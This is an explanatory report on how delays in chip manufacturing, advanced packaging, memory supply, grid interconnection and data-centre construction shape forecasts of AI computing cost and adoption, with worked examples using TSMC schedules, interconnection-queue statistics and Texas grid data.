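# How delays in chip manufacturing and electricity supply affect forecasts of AI cost and adoption

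## The steps from chip factories and power lines to the price and use of AI

AI runs on specialised chips in data centres, and these chips use large amounts of electricity. The price of AI therefore depends partly on events such as a manufacturer deciding to build a chip factory or a utility putting up a power line. Several steps lie between such an event and its effect on the price, and some take days while others take years. A forecast that treats the slow steps as immediate may get the direction of change right but be badly wrong about when it happens.

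Most of the vocabulary for describing these steps comes from system dynamics, a branch of modelling that simulates how quantities build up and affect each other over time. A causal link is one step in a chain, where a change in one quantity changes the next. A stock is an accumulated quantity, such as all the AI chips now installed, and a flow is the amount added or removed per year. A lead time is the time from a commitment, such as an order, to usable output, and is hard to interpret unless both the commitment and the output are specified.

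*All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes a test that suggests stocks and flows are harder to understand than they look. MIT graduate students saw a graph of water running into and out of a bathtub and had to sketch the water level. Only 36 percent got it right, and many copied the shape of the flow. The same mistake is easy to make with chips. Sales can fall for a year while the number of installed chips keeps rising, because that number rises as long as more chips enter service than leave it.

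### The chain, link by link

The chain starts with the process node, a generation of chip-manufacturing technology such as TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, so a chip can do more arithmetic per unit of electricity. But costs don't change until a fab (a chip factory) runs the new node in volume, and someone has to commit the money for that fab years ahead.

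To make an AI chip, a manufacturer needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as well as processors. HBM is stacked memory placed beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory into one module. Chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link" (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

The data centre and its electricity form a parallel branch. A developer needs a building, cooling equipment and usually a grid connection, which means joining an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study and approval to connect. Together, the two branches produce energised capacity, which is data-centre capacity that has both working chips and electricity, and so can run AI. Either branch can easily be ready before the other. According to the consultancy McKinsey, Microsoft's finance chief told investors in October 2025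 that the company's cloud business had been short of capacity for several quarters. Microsoft had AI chips it could not deploy because it lacked data-centre space with power.

Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million, which need over 10 gigawatts of power. The unit is rough. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

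How much new capacity comes into use depends on whichever branch is shorter. Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, simulate the whole chain for DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, and compute the share of planned data centres that companies can actually build as

share built = min(available grid power ÷ power required, available chips ÷ chips required).

Suppose developers want 10 gigawatts of new data centres, the grid can power 6 and chipmakers can equip 8. Developers get 6 gigawatts, and chips for another 2 sit in storage. Power is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits the total. Adding more of any other input, such as chips from another fab, would not raise that total.

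The main limit on AI computing has changed quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, names packaging in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and chip production in 2026. A month later, Yu's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (2026) took the opposite view, and in late November DIGITIMES's *Time-to-Power成AI工廠建置的關鍵瓶頸* (2026) again described a bottleneck moving from computing to electricity. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because chip output can limit the world total while many individual sites wait for power, and CNAS notes that the tightest constraint differs from company to company. CNAS has good evidence for a chip shortage in early 2026, when TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines near or above full capacity and reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more.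 It is less clear whether the shortage lasted until November. A five-year forecast shouldn't assume that today's constraint will last.

The chip and power branches can also slow each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand.

Energised capacity leads on to cost per computation, which is the full cost of owning and running the equipment divided by the arithmetic it performs. Özgün and colleagues include chips, buildings, racks, power supply and running costs. In their model the cost of a processor die follows a learning curve,

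C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^−λ,

where Q is everything produced so far, C₀ is the cost when cumulative output stood at Q₀, and λ sets how fast manufacturers learn. With an illustrative λ of 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output takes about a fifth off the cost. The saving comes only as output piles up, which is one more wait. Cost per computation is also quite different from the price of a chip. Nvidia's flagship went from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, by Epoch AI's figures, and the newer chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

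The price a seller charges can move in the opposite direction from cost. CNAS reports that the rental price of an H100 was higher in 2026 than several years earlier because demand had outgrown supply. Price then affects adoption, meaning how many people and firms use AI and how deeply they use it. Depth of use grows more slowly than the number of users. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter reported redesigning their workflows around it.

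AI use brings in revenue, which helps pay for the new fabs, chips and data centres that support further use. Companies also invest based on expectations, so their spending is only loosely tied to current revenue. In a June calculation by Epoch AI, listed in its *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that only part of a year's spending pays for computing that comes online that year, while much of the rest goes to set-up.

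### Five reasons a link takes time

The most obvious reason for the delays is that physical construction takes time, and doubling the budget won't halve the wait. For AI, the clearest example is the chip factory, or fab, which takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, according to CNAS, partly because it needs clean rooms to keep dust off the silicon.

Other time goes on waiting in a queue while nobody works on the project at all. A simple formula covers this, Little's law: the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate times the average time each item spends there. In a steady state arrivals match completions, so

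average wait = number waiting ÷ completions per year.

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the law to a doughnut shop and a chip factory. If the shop has ten customers inside and serves 200 an hour, the average wait is three minutes. If the factory starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process, a wafer takes 45 days to get through. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because an item in a queue is also waiting, so adding up the queue's length over all the days gives the same total as adding up the days each item waits.

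In a hypothetical interconnection queue of 300 projects, where 60 leave each year, the average stay is 300 ÷ 60 = 5 years. The 60 must include projects that withdraw as well as those that get connected. If only 20 of the 60 get connected, dividing 300 by 20 gives 15 years, which is longer than a typical project waits.

The other caution is that when a queue is growing, records of finished projects understate how long a new applicant should expect to wait. Suppose a queue starts with 300 projects, and each year 90 join and 60 leave, in order of arrival. After three years it holds 390, and a new project faces a wait of 6.5 years. If the queue had been growing at that pace all along, the projects leaving at that moment would have waited only about 4.3 years, because they joined when it was shorter. Little makes the general point that the formula puts its users "in the measurement business, not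 the forecasting business".

Permissions add time when each one has to wait for the one before. Three six-month approvals take eighteen months in sequence but only six if they run at the same time. When a local grid can't carry a new data centre, the utility must first build lines and substations, which McKinsey notes need land and permits of their own. One refusal can delay every later step, as happened to developers in New York in July 2026, when the governor signed a statewide freeze on permits for large data centres.

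After a better product goes on sale, most people keep using the old one. If drivers replace one car in fifteen each year and every new car is electric from today, only a fifth of the cars on the road will be electric in three years. AI chips turn over in the same way, but faster. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 Nvidia's new B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, though these figures cover sales, not the machines already running. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace held steady and nobody retired a chip, the latest year's sales would make up 60 percent of all installed computing power. Old chips therefore slow the shift to new technology much less than old cars do. In a shortage, however, owners keep their old chips longer. Meta has extended the planned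 life of some older data centres because it can't get new servers fast enough.

The remaining cause is the time people need to notice a change and decide how to respond. A household may learn that its electricity has become more expensive only when the quarterly bill comes, and then take another month to switch supplier. Chipmakers were also slow to respond to the demand for AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but according to CNAS, capital spending at TSMC and the main memory makers was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They were cautious because customers had ordered the same chips twice during the pandemic shortage, and the manufacturers that expanded to serve them lost money. That caution persists. *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (ServerNews, October 2026), citing The Register, described TSMC sending staff to check how far along American data centres were and whether they would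 have power. According to reports in June 2026, builders had started on only half of the US centres due to open that year.

### Fast links, slow links and arrows without times

Some steps happen quickly. A company can cut a price overnight or release a software update in an afternoon. It can also ration use. When demand for Claude exceeded capacity, Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours, which CNAS cites as a sign of the shortage.

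Confusing the speeds of these steps leads to wrong explanations as well as wrong dates. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar doubles only about every two and a half years, or roughly 1.3 times per year. Most of the fall in cost must therefore have come from something other than better chips, presumably in large part from better models and software. Forecasters who attribute it to new fabs will greatly overestimate how much the next fab will lower costs.

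A causal loop diagram is a common way to draw such a chain, with arrows running from cause to effect. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) represents a delay by breaking the arrow with two parallel lines, but these lines don't show how long the delay is. Suppose a diagram has arrows from chips and power to energised capacity, and another from capacity to price. If the chips take one year, the power two, and the price a further six months, the price moves after two and a half years. If the chips take three years and the power five, with the same six months at the end, the price moves after five and a half. The diagram is identical in both cases. It also doesn't show that halving the chip time would bring neither date forward, because power takes longer.

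Simulations can produce dates, but those dates are only as accurate as the delays they assume. Özgün and colleagues write that investment raises grid capacity "after some delay", and they assume fairly smooth grid expansion. The grid is not a limit at all in their main run, and when they cut the available power to a half or a quarter, the limit begins to show in the 2030s. Yet CNAS calls power the most common constraint of 2024 and 2025. Part of the gap probably comes from geography, since the model leaves out regional differences in supply, and a grid can be full in Virginia while other places have power to spare. Even so, the model's timing is far off, although it includes all the right causal links.

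The first step in estimating a date from the chain is to identify when each delay starts and ends. McKinsey gives about five years for the median new American power plant to go from interconnection request to commercial operation. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how long a data centre waits for electricity, so using it for that purpose would be a mistake.

The next step is to measure each link separately. When Epoch AI compares chip demand with supply, it shifts each quarter's shipments back by a different manufacturing lag for each component, so that memory, for example, counts in the quarter when the chipmaker used it.

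The forecaster then combines the delays, which requires knowing how arrivals are spread over time as well as how long the delays are. In a fixed delay, every item arrives the same length of time after it was ordered. In a distributed delay, arrivals spread around an average time, some early and some very late. In both cases, the forecaster has to count the supply line, meaning what companies have ordered or started but not yet received, before adding anything new. The forecaster then needs to check the combined result against events, ideally ones that were not used to set the numbers. Policy conclusions come last, because a subsidy or a faster permit shortens one step, and its value depends on whether that step was holding up the others.

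## How long new chip supply takes

The chip branch of the chain starts with a manufacturer's decision to invest and ends with a server ready for a data centre. Some stages happen once for each fab: getting permits, putting up the building, installing the machines and learning to run them well. Others repeat for every chip. A fab has to process each wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many processor dies, and other plants then package the dies with memory and build them into servers.

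### From the decision to a working fab

The decision to add chip capacity has no clear starting date. TSMC asks its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, how many chips they will want, and then lowers the total. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, explained on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he believed each customer was honest, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC began 2026 planning $52 billion to $56 billion of capital spending, and by July it had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and more expensive machines as the second, so not all of the extra spending will produce more chips.

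Wei also said that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and ramp up production. Another fab for a process that TSMC already knows would take less time, because the research is already done.

How long permits take depends heavily on location. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, cites a White House report that air-pollution permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for some large US projects. It also quotes an average of 4.5 years for federal environmental reviews, but that average covers 1,276 reviews across the whole economy, and a fab needs a review only if government involvement makes it a "major federal action".

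The wait is much shorter where a government has prepared the land. Officials in Tainan, the Taiwanese city where TSMC has 20 chip and packaging plants, say that when the company's construction team visited in late 2025, they could have handed over a site within three months. That figure excludes the time for zoning and land development, which the city had already finished. TSMC signed for 50-year rights to 22 plots in June 2026, as ETtoday reported in *展現「台南速度」！台積電擴廠用地簽約完成 鞏固全球晶圓生產重鎮* (2026). By October it had started building a 2-nanometre fab on the city's land, according to 蔡's *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套* (2026).

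VerWey analysed 635 new fabs around the world from 1990 to 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started, a little under two years. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with Taiwan at 654. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22.

These historical figures probably understate the wait. VerWey measures from the start of construction to the start of production, which excludes permits and design and can end long before the fab reaches full capacity. The sample also includes only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so it leaves out abandoned projects and, among fabs begun in 2018 or 2019, those that took longer. Size also affects construction time. Four very large Taiwanese fabs, each able to process at least 100,000 wafers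 a month, took 731 days on average.

Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, says that designing, permitting and building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the longer American timeline to slow permits and to building sites that don't run around the clock.

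VerWey estimates that the building accounts for only 20 to 40 percent of a new fab's capital cost. Machines account for much of the rest. Manufacturers order machines long before the building is ready, so the two waits overlap, and adding them together would overstate the delay. Suppose permits take 12 months, the building takes another 18, and the machines arrive 24 months after the project begins. Installation starts at month 30, when the building is ready, and delivering the machines sooner would not bring that date forward.

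TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an idea of how long it takes to install machines in a new fab. In April 2026 the news service Focus Taiwan reported that construction was complete. In October TSMC was still moving machines in and expected production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese transcript of its earnings call that 张 published in *台积电法说会*. On that schedule, volume production will start at least 15 months after the building was finished.

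Even then, the fab starts well below full output, and many of its first dies don't work. The share that do work is the yield, and

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield.

If a fab's output climbs steadily from zero to the full rate over a year while its yield climbs from 50 to 80 percent, it will make about 44 percent as many good dies that year as in a year at the full rate and 80 percent yield.

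TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows how gradually chip production ramps up. The process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. It brought in 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, and according to 张's transcript, TSMC plans to more than double its capacity in 2027. Early output is also expensive, so a better process can raise a manufacturer's average costs before it lowers them. TSMC expected the ramp to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, in the second half of 2026.

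### From the wafer to the server

Three to five months is a reasonable working assumption for how long a wafer spends in a leading-edge fab, based on a rough estimate from TSMC's accounts. At the end of September 2026, the company held 82 days of inventory, meaning that its stock was worth 82 days of production costs. A half-processed wafer counts at roughly half its final cost, so if the whole stock were wafers in process, each would spend about 164 days in the fab. The real time is shorter because the stock also includes raw materials and finished wafers.

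Packaging, testing and server assembly take weeks to a few months when all the parts are on hand. Nvidia announced in September 2022 that its H100 was in full production, and server makers planned to start selling systems with it the following month.

The longer waits come from part shortages. Suppose a packaging plant can finish 10,000 modules a month, but dies for 12,000 arrive each month. After six months, dies for 12,000 modules are waiting, and new arrivals wait 1.2 months before packaging starts, even though packaging itself takes no longer than before.

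Almost any part can cause such a queue. In July 2026 Wei said that machines for testing finished chips were in short supply, as were power-management chips, which are made with old processes such as 90-nanometre. A shortage of these older chips can delay a server that uses the most advanced processors.

### Existing lines, upgraded fabs and new fabs

Existing production lines are the fastest source of additional chips, because engineers can tune the machines to process more wafers or shift work between processes that share equipment. The only unavoidable delay is the few months it takes to process and package the extra wafers.

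TSMC's results suggest that chip supply can grow substantially without new fabs. Its 3-nanometre process brought in 30 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 33 percent in the third, while total revenue grew by 16 percent. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue rose by about 28 percent before any of the new 3-nanometre fabs had opened. Higher prices and sales from stock may explain part of the increase.

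Upgrading an existing fab should take quarters, whereas building a new one takes years, because an upgrade needs no new land or building. The work consists of moving, replacing and retesting machines. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3-nanometre. Permits can slow an upgrade too. VerWey describes a flexible air permit that let Intel make between 150 and 200 changes at a fab in Oregon without a separate federal review for each, which saved the company "hundreds of business days".

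Both of these routes can add only limited supply. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already about full in early 2026. Each converted machine is one fewer for 5-nanometre chips, a family that includes the H100, so the loss of older chips partly offsets what AI companies gain in new ones.

A new fab isn't limited in this way, but it takes two to three years to build, according to TSMC's April call, as reported in techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, and then more time to ramp up production. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it made an exception for 3-nanometre because demand was so strong. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu takes the decision as a sign of confidence that demand will last for years. Demand would have to last that long for a new fab to be worthwhile, because one approved today will add little supply before 2029.

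Customers can't easily avoid the wait by changing manufacturer. Wei estimated that adopting another company's process takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the process, try it on test chips and wait for capacity. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and five years may be too high. But designers tailor a chip to one manufacturer's process, so they can't send the same design to another without changing it.

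### From a new process to an AI chip

Better AI chips can arrive more than two years after a new manufacturing process enters volume production, though news of the process often leads people to expect them soon. TSMC began volume production of its 5-nanometre process in the second quarter of 2020, and the chips went into phones such as the iPhone 12 that autumn. The first large-volume AI chip in the 5-nanometre family was Nvidia's H100, which uses a version of the process adapted for the company. It reached full production in September 2022 and sold in large numbers only from 2023.

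Part of the reason is that AI dies are big. In a simple model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one defect ruins a die, so

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Early in the life of a process D might be 0.2. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 82 percent, while an AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 20 percent. When D has fallen to 0.05, the figures are 95 and 67 percent. The phone chip was profitable from the start, and the AI chip had to wait. Designers soften the effect by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the die, so real yields for large dies are better than the formula suggests.

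Wei reported a yield close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit memory test chip made with A14, the TSMC process that follows 2-nanometre. That is a good sign for the process, but by the same arithmetic it is weak evidence of the yield of a large AI die. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A14 should use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2-nanometre at the same speed, and so do about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computation per unit of electricity.

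The lag may be shorter for newer processes than it was for the H100. TSMC says that AI and other high-performance computing, along with smartphones, are driving demand for its 2-nanometre process, and customers from both groups have shown strong interest in its A14 process. AI companies now have the money to compete with phone makers for early capacity. A forecaster could use two to three years as the slow case and check for announced products that would arrive sooner.

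Manufacturers sometimes choose to wait before adopting new equipment. High-NA lithography machines, the newest from the Dutch company ASML, can print finer patterns than TSMC's current machines. ASML shipped the first to Intel in late 2023, but TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030. Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then.

One drawback is that a High-NA machine prints only half the usual area at a time. A manufacturer might have to print a large AI die in two halves and join them precisely, which an analyst on the July call raised as a possible barrier. TSMC plans to introduce larger masks, the plates that carry the pattern, in 2031, presumably to help with this. When another analyst suggested in October that TSMC was falling behind its rivals, Wei denied that adopting the machines later was a disadvantage. Anyone who based a forecast on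 when ASML shipped the first machine would have expected TSMC's High-NA chips years too early.

### Packaging, memory and the scarcest part

Epoch AI found in March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic dies (the processors themselves), limited AI chip output in 2025. An extra logic fab that year would have added almost nothing to the supply of AI chips.

Dies were probably easier to get because AI companies could outbid makers of phone and PC chips, which also use leading-edge wafers. HBM and the most advanced packaging go mostly to AI chips already, which leaves few other buyers to outbid. The wafer capacity that AI companies could bid away from other buyers has since shrunk. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones only 21 percent.

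In July 2026 Wei said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because it would help customers use more of TSMC's wafers. That suggests some customers could get wafers but couldn't get them packaged. But 3-nanometre wafers were also in very short supply. When an analyst asked whether demand was 30 to 50 percent above supply, Wei said only that the gap was "very big". Earlier in the year, CNAS had ranked chip production as the main constraint.

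In late 2026, packaging was probably the scarcest part, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind. HBM's rank is less clear. Wei said he didn't want to comment on memory, though he did say he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent. That margin is consistent with a severe shortage but doesn't show whether HBM or packaging ran out first.

A packaging shortage should ease sooner than a shortage of wafers or HBM. Packaging equipment costs less than a logic fab. TSMC puts 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget into advanced processes and only 10 to 20 percent into packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. Customers can also turn to Intel for some of their packaging. Memory is made in fabs, and a new one takes a similar time to build as a logic fab.

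The packaging shortage may ease more slowly than one would expect from the number of packaging plants, because the packages are growing. Engineers measure them in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once. TSMC already makes packages of 5 reticles in volume and is developing versions of 9 and 14. If a plant can handle a fixed total area, moving from 5 reticles to 9 cuts the number of packages by 44 percent. Each larger package holds more computing power, so a forecast based on the number of packages would show a fall in supply that hadn't happened. Newer packaging methods might lower the cost, but in July Wei expected TSMC's pilot line for them to need about another year before customers could use it in production.

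### Reading TSMC's dates

TSMC gave production dates for its new 3-nanometre fabs in April 2026 and updated them in October.

| Fab | Date given in April 2026 | Date given in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second addition | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |
| Arizona, second fab | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
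| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 2028 |

The schedule for TSMC's second Tainan addition looks remarkably short. TSMC announced the addition on October 15, 2026, with production due roughly 14 to 21 months later. Exyte's figure of 19 months for Taiwan would just fit that schedule. VerWey's Taiwanese average of 654 days, counted from the announcement, would end in late July 2028, which is slightly too late. TSMC's own figure of two to three years would end in October 2028 at the earliest. Either TSMC will build unusually fast or it started work before the announcement.

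Local statements don't show whether TSMC had the land, a building or any of the permits for its new 3-nanometre fab before the announcement. Tainan's mayor, quoted in 三立新聞網's *黃偉哲曝努力過程* (2026), linked the new fab to the city's work preparing land, but the contract TSMC signed in June was for the 2-nanometre fab. In October the city promised help with land, water, power and building procedures without naming a site for the 3-nanometre fab.

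In April 2026 TSMC told investors that it was adding a fab in Tainan and that production would start in the first half of 2027, at most about 14 months later. If building a fab takes at least two years, construction had begun by mid-2025. A forecaster who measured lead time from the April statement would greatly underestimate how long a new fab takes.

In Arizona the same method gives a much longer time. TSMC said in December 2022 that it had started building the second fab and expected production in 2026. The third quarter of 2027 is more than four and a half years after that statement. That quarter is within the range TSMC gave in April, so the expected date has moved earlier by a few months at most and is still later than the original 2026 date. The press release came early in one project and late in the other, so it is a poor starting point for comparing them. The start of construction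 or the first large equipment order would be better.

Forecasters also need to choose the end of the period carefully. If the second Tainan addition starts its first production wafers in April 2028, processing takes four months, and packaging, testing and server assembly take three more, the first servers will be ready around November. Because production ramps up gradually, most of the fab's early output will arrive in 2029. A forecast that assumes full output from the day of the first wafer would count a large amount of computing capacity in 2028 that won't exist until a year later.

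A company that builds many fabs at once finishes them more often than the average build time for one fab might suggest. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026, counting packaging plants. If each takes two and a half years and the number under construction holds steady, Little's law gives 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 completions a year, or one every six or seven weeks. If TSMC built them one at a time, it would finish one every two and a half years. But TSMC has been speeding up its building programme, so the number under construction is probably still growing, which would mean fewer than eight completions over the next year or so.

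## How long electricity and data centres take

A finished server needs a building with cooling and a supply of electricity. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), an engineering review, gives typical times of 18 to 36 months for building a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. Both can happen at the same time, so the grid work usually determines when the data centre opens. But the wait for the grid varies greatly between cities, and some developers avoid much of it by generating their own electricity.

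### From the request to switching on

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size at a certain site. Engineers then work out how much power the nearby lines and substations can carry, subtract what the operator has already promised to others, and compare the remainder with the most the new site might draw when demand peaks. If a substation can carry 500 megawatts and the operator has promised 350, a data centre that wants 300 will need an upgrade, even if the substation has room for it on all but a few days of the year.

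The studies take longer when many developers apply at once. According to ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid for most of Texas, its engineers used to study large requests one at a time. Each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which the engineers then had to redo. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT studies large projects in batches. For the first batch, Batch Zero, developers had to submit their technical studies by July 10, 2026. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power each could have, and to publish the final plan for grid upgrades that autumn.

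On that schedule, a project spends about 15 months in the process before the plan for its upgrades is final. Many Batch Zero projects had started their studies under the old rules, so their full wait is longer. These dates are uncertain because in August the governor paused new approvals until the state finished an audit, Utility Dive reported.

After the study, ERCOT may offer the developer all the power it asked for, part of it, or none until a later batch. A Batch Zero developer then has until about June 2027 to commit by putting up financial security and proving that it controls the land.

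The upgrades may include new transmission lines, but almost every large site needs transformers and switchgear. Transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the site can use. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, disconnects any part with a fault. Song and colleagues cite International Energy Agency figures showing that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

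Lead times have since stabilised somewhat, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most critical items still take more than a year, though, and several big manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for three to four years. Buyers wait three to five years for one small part that a large transformer can't ship without. New factories will help only slowly. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia that probably won't open until 2028.

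Large companies shorten the wait by ordering early. Suppose a developer signs its grid agreement in month 24 and a transformer takes 30 months to arrive. The transformer comes in month 54 if the developer orders it on signing, but in month 36 if it orders in month 6, while engineers are still studying its connection request. Ordering early is risky because the request might fail. Manufacturers also want money up front to hold a place in the queue, so companies with less cash tend to wait longer for the same equipment.

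Finally, the developer and the grid operator test the connection and switch it on. A fault at this point can still delay the opening.

The data centre can also be late. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer that had never built a data centre in the United States, aimed to have 100 megawatts ready in New Jersey by the end of the year for the cloud company Nebius. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded from satellite images that only about 25 megawatts had power in mid-December. They estimate that the first 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months, which is still very fast for the industry.

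Song and colleagues also list the whole wait, from planning to connection, in the main data-centre markets.

| Place | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 |
| Frankfurt, London, Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Singapore | 4 |
| Sydney | 3 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 2 |

These are single rounded figures, and projects in the same city may differ a great deal. The Dallas figure may be out of date now that Texas has changed its process. Still, the range is wide enough that a forecast based on one national or global average will be wrong for most sites.

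### The five-year figure is for power plants

The figure of a five-year wait for American power plants usually comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks plants and large batteries that have applied to connect to the grid. Its report *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025) found that the median project completed in 2024 took 55 months from connection request to operation, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The next edition puts the median for 2025 at more than five years, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

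"Interconnection queue" can mean the waiting list for power plants or the one for data centres. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes the queue as the delay for "large loads or new generation" and says it exceeds five years in some regions. A reader could easily take five years as the wait for a data centre, which would be twice the table's figure for Dallas and half its figure for Amsterdam.

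A shortage of power plants can also delay data centres, since a connection is of little use if the region has no electricity to spare. But that shortage affects every new user in the region. The time one solar farm spent in the queue is a poor guide to when a particular data centre will be connected.

The five-year figure can mislead even a forecaster interested in power plants, because it is the median for completed projects and excludes withdrawn ones. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had been withdrawn. The other 12 percent or so was still waiting after at least five years, so any of those projects that finish will have taken longer than the median.

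If developers request 100 gigawatts of new power plants today and the historical pattern holds, they will eventually build between 13 and 25 gigawatts. A forecaster who knew only the median time to completion would instead expect about 50 gigawatts to be running in five years. A signed grid agreement makes a project much more likely to go ahead, but more than 40 percent of projects withdraw even after signing one.

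The figure is also out of date by the time anyone publishes it. A plant that opened in 2025 after a five-year wait applied in about 2020, under rules that many grid operators have since replaced. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through a backlog. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) describes a new process with a target of one to two years for the studies, not including the construction that follows. There are early signs of improvement elsewhere. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5.

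### Most requests never become data centres

Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had 293 gigawatts of data-centre requests in November 2026, according to WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026). Its demand peaked at 33.3 gigawatts in the third quarter, 6 percent above the previous year's record, according to EconoTimes' *Sempra Adjusted Q3 Earnings Rise* (2026). If peak demand kept growing by the same amount each year, about 1.9 gigawatts, adding 293 gigawatts would take about 150 years. Across Texas, the grid operator ERCOT had more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large users by mid-2026, nearly 90 percent of them data centres. The state's record demand was 85.5 gigawatts.

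One reason for the huge totals is that a request costs little compared with a data centre. Oncor (2026) held about $5.9 billion of security from its applicants, including power plants, in August. That is less than $20 million for each gigawatt that large users had requested. Building a gigawatt of data centres in Dallas costs $10 billion to $11 billion, according to Song and colleagues' figures. Many developers probably also file several requests and wait to see which succeeds, according to experts who spoke to Latitude Media for *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

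Oncor's estimates of serious demand are much lower than its total requests. In August 2025 it had about 200 gigawatts of requests and considered roughly 20 percent of that, or 40 gigawatts, signed or very likely, according to Utility Dive. A year later requests had grown by almost half, to 298 gigawatts, but only 44 gigawatts had qualified for Batch Zero. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that serious demand hardly grew.

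Oncor had also sent ERCOT a forecast of 127 gigawatts earlier in 2026, before ERCOT set the Batch Zero criteria. According to Oncor's presentation to Texas legislators, *House State Affairs Interim Hearing on Data Centers* (Lloyd, 2026), developers had to show that they controlled the site, make a financial commitment and disclose any duplicate requests before their projects could count in that year's transmission planning. Oncor therefore produced totals of 298, 127 and 44 gigawatts within a few months, and a forecaster who picks the wrong one could be off by a factor of nearly seven.

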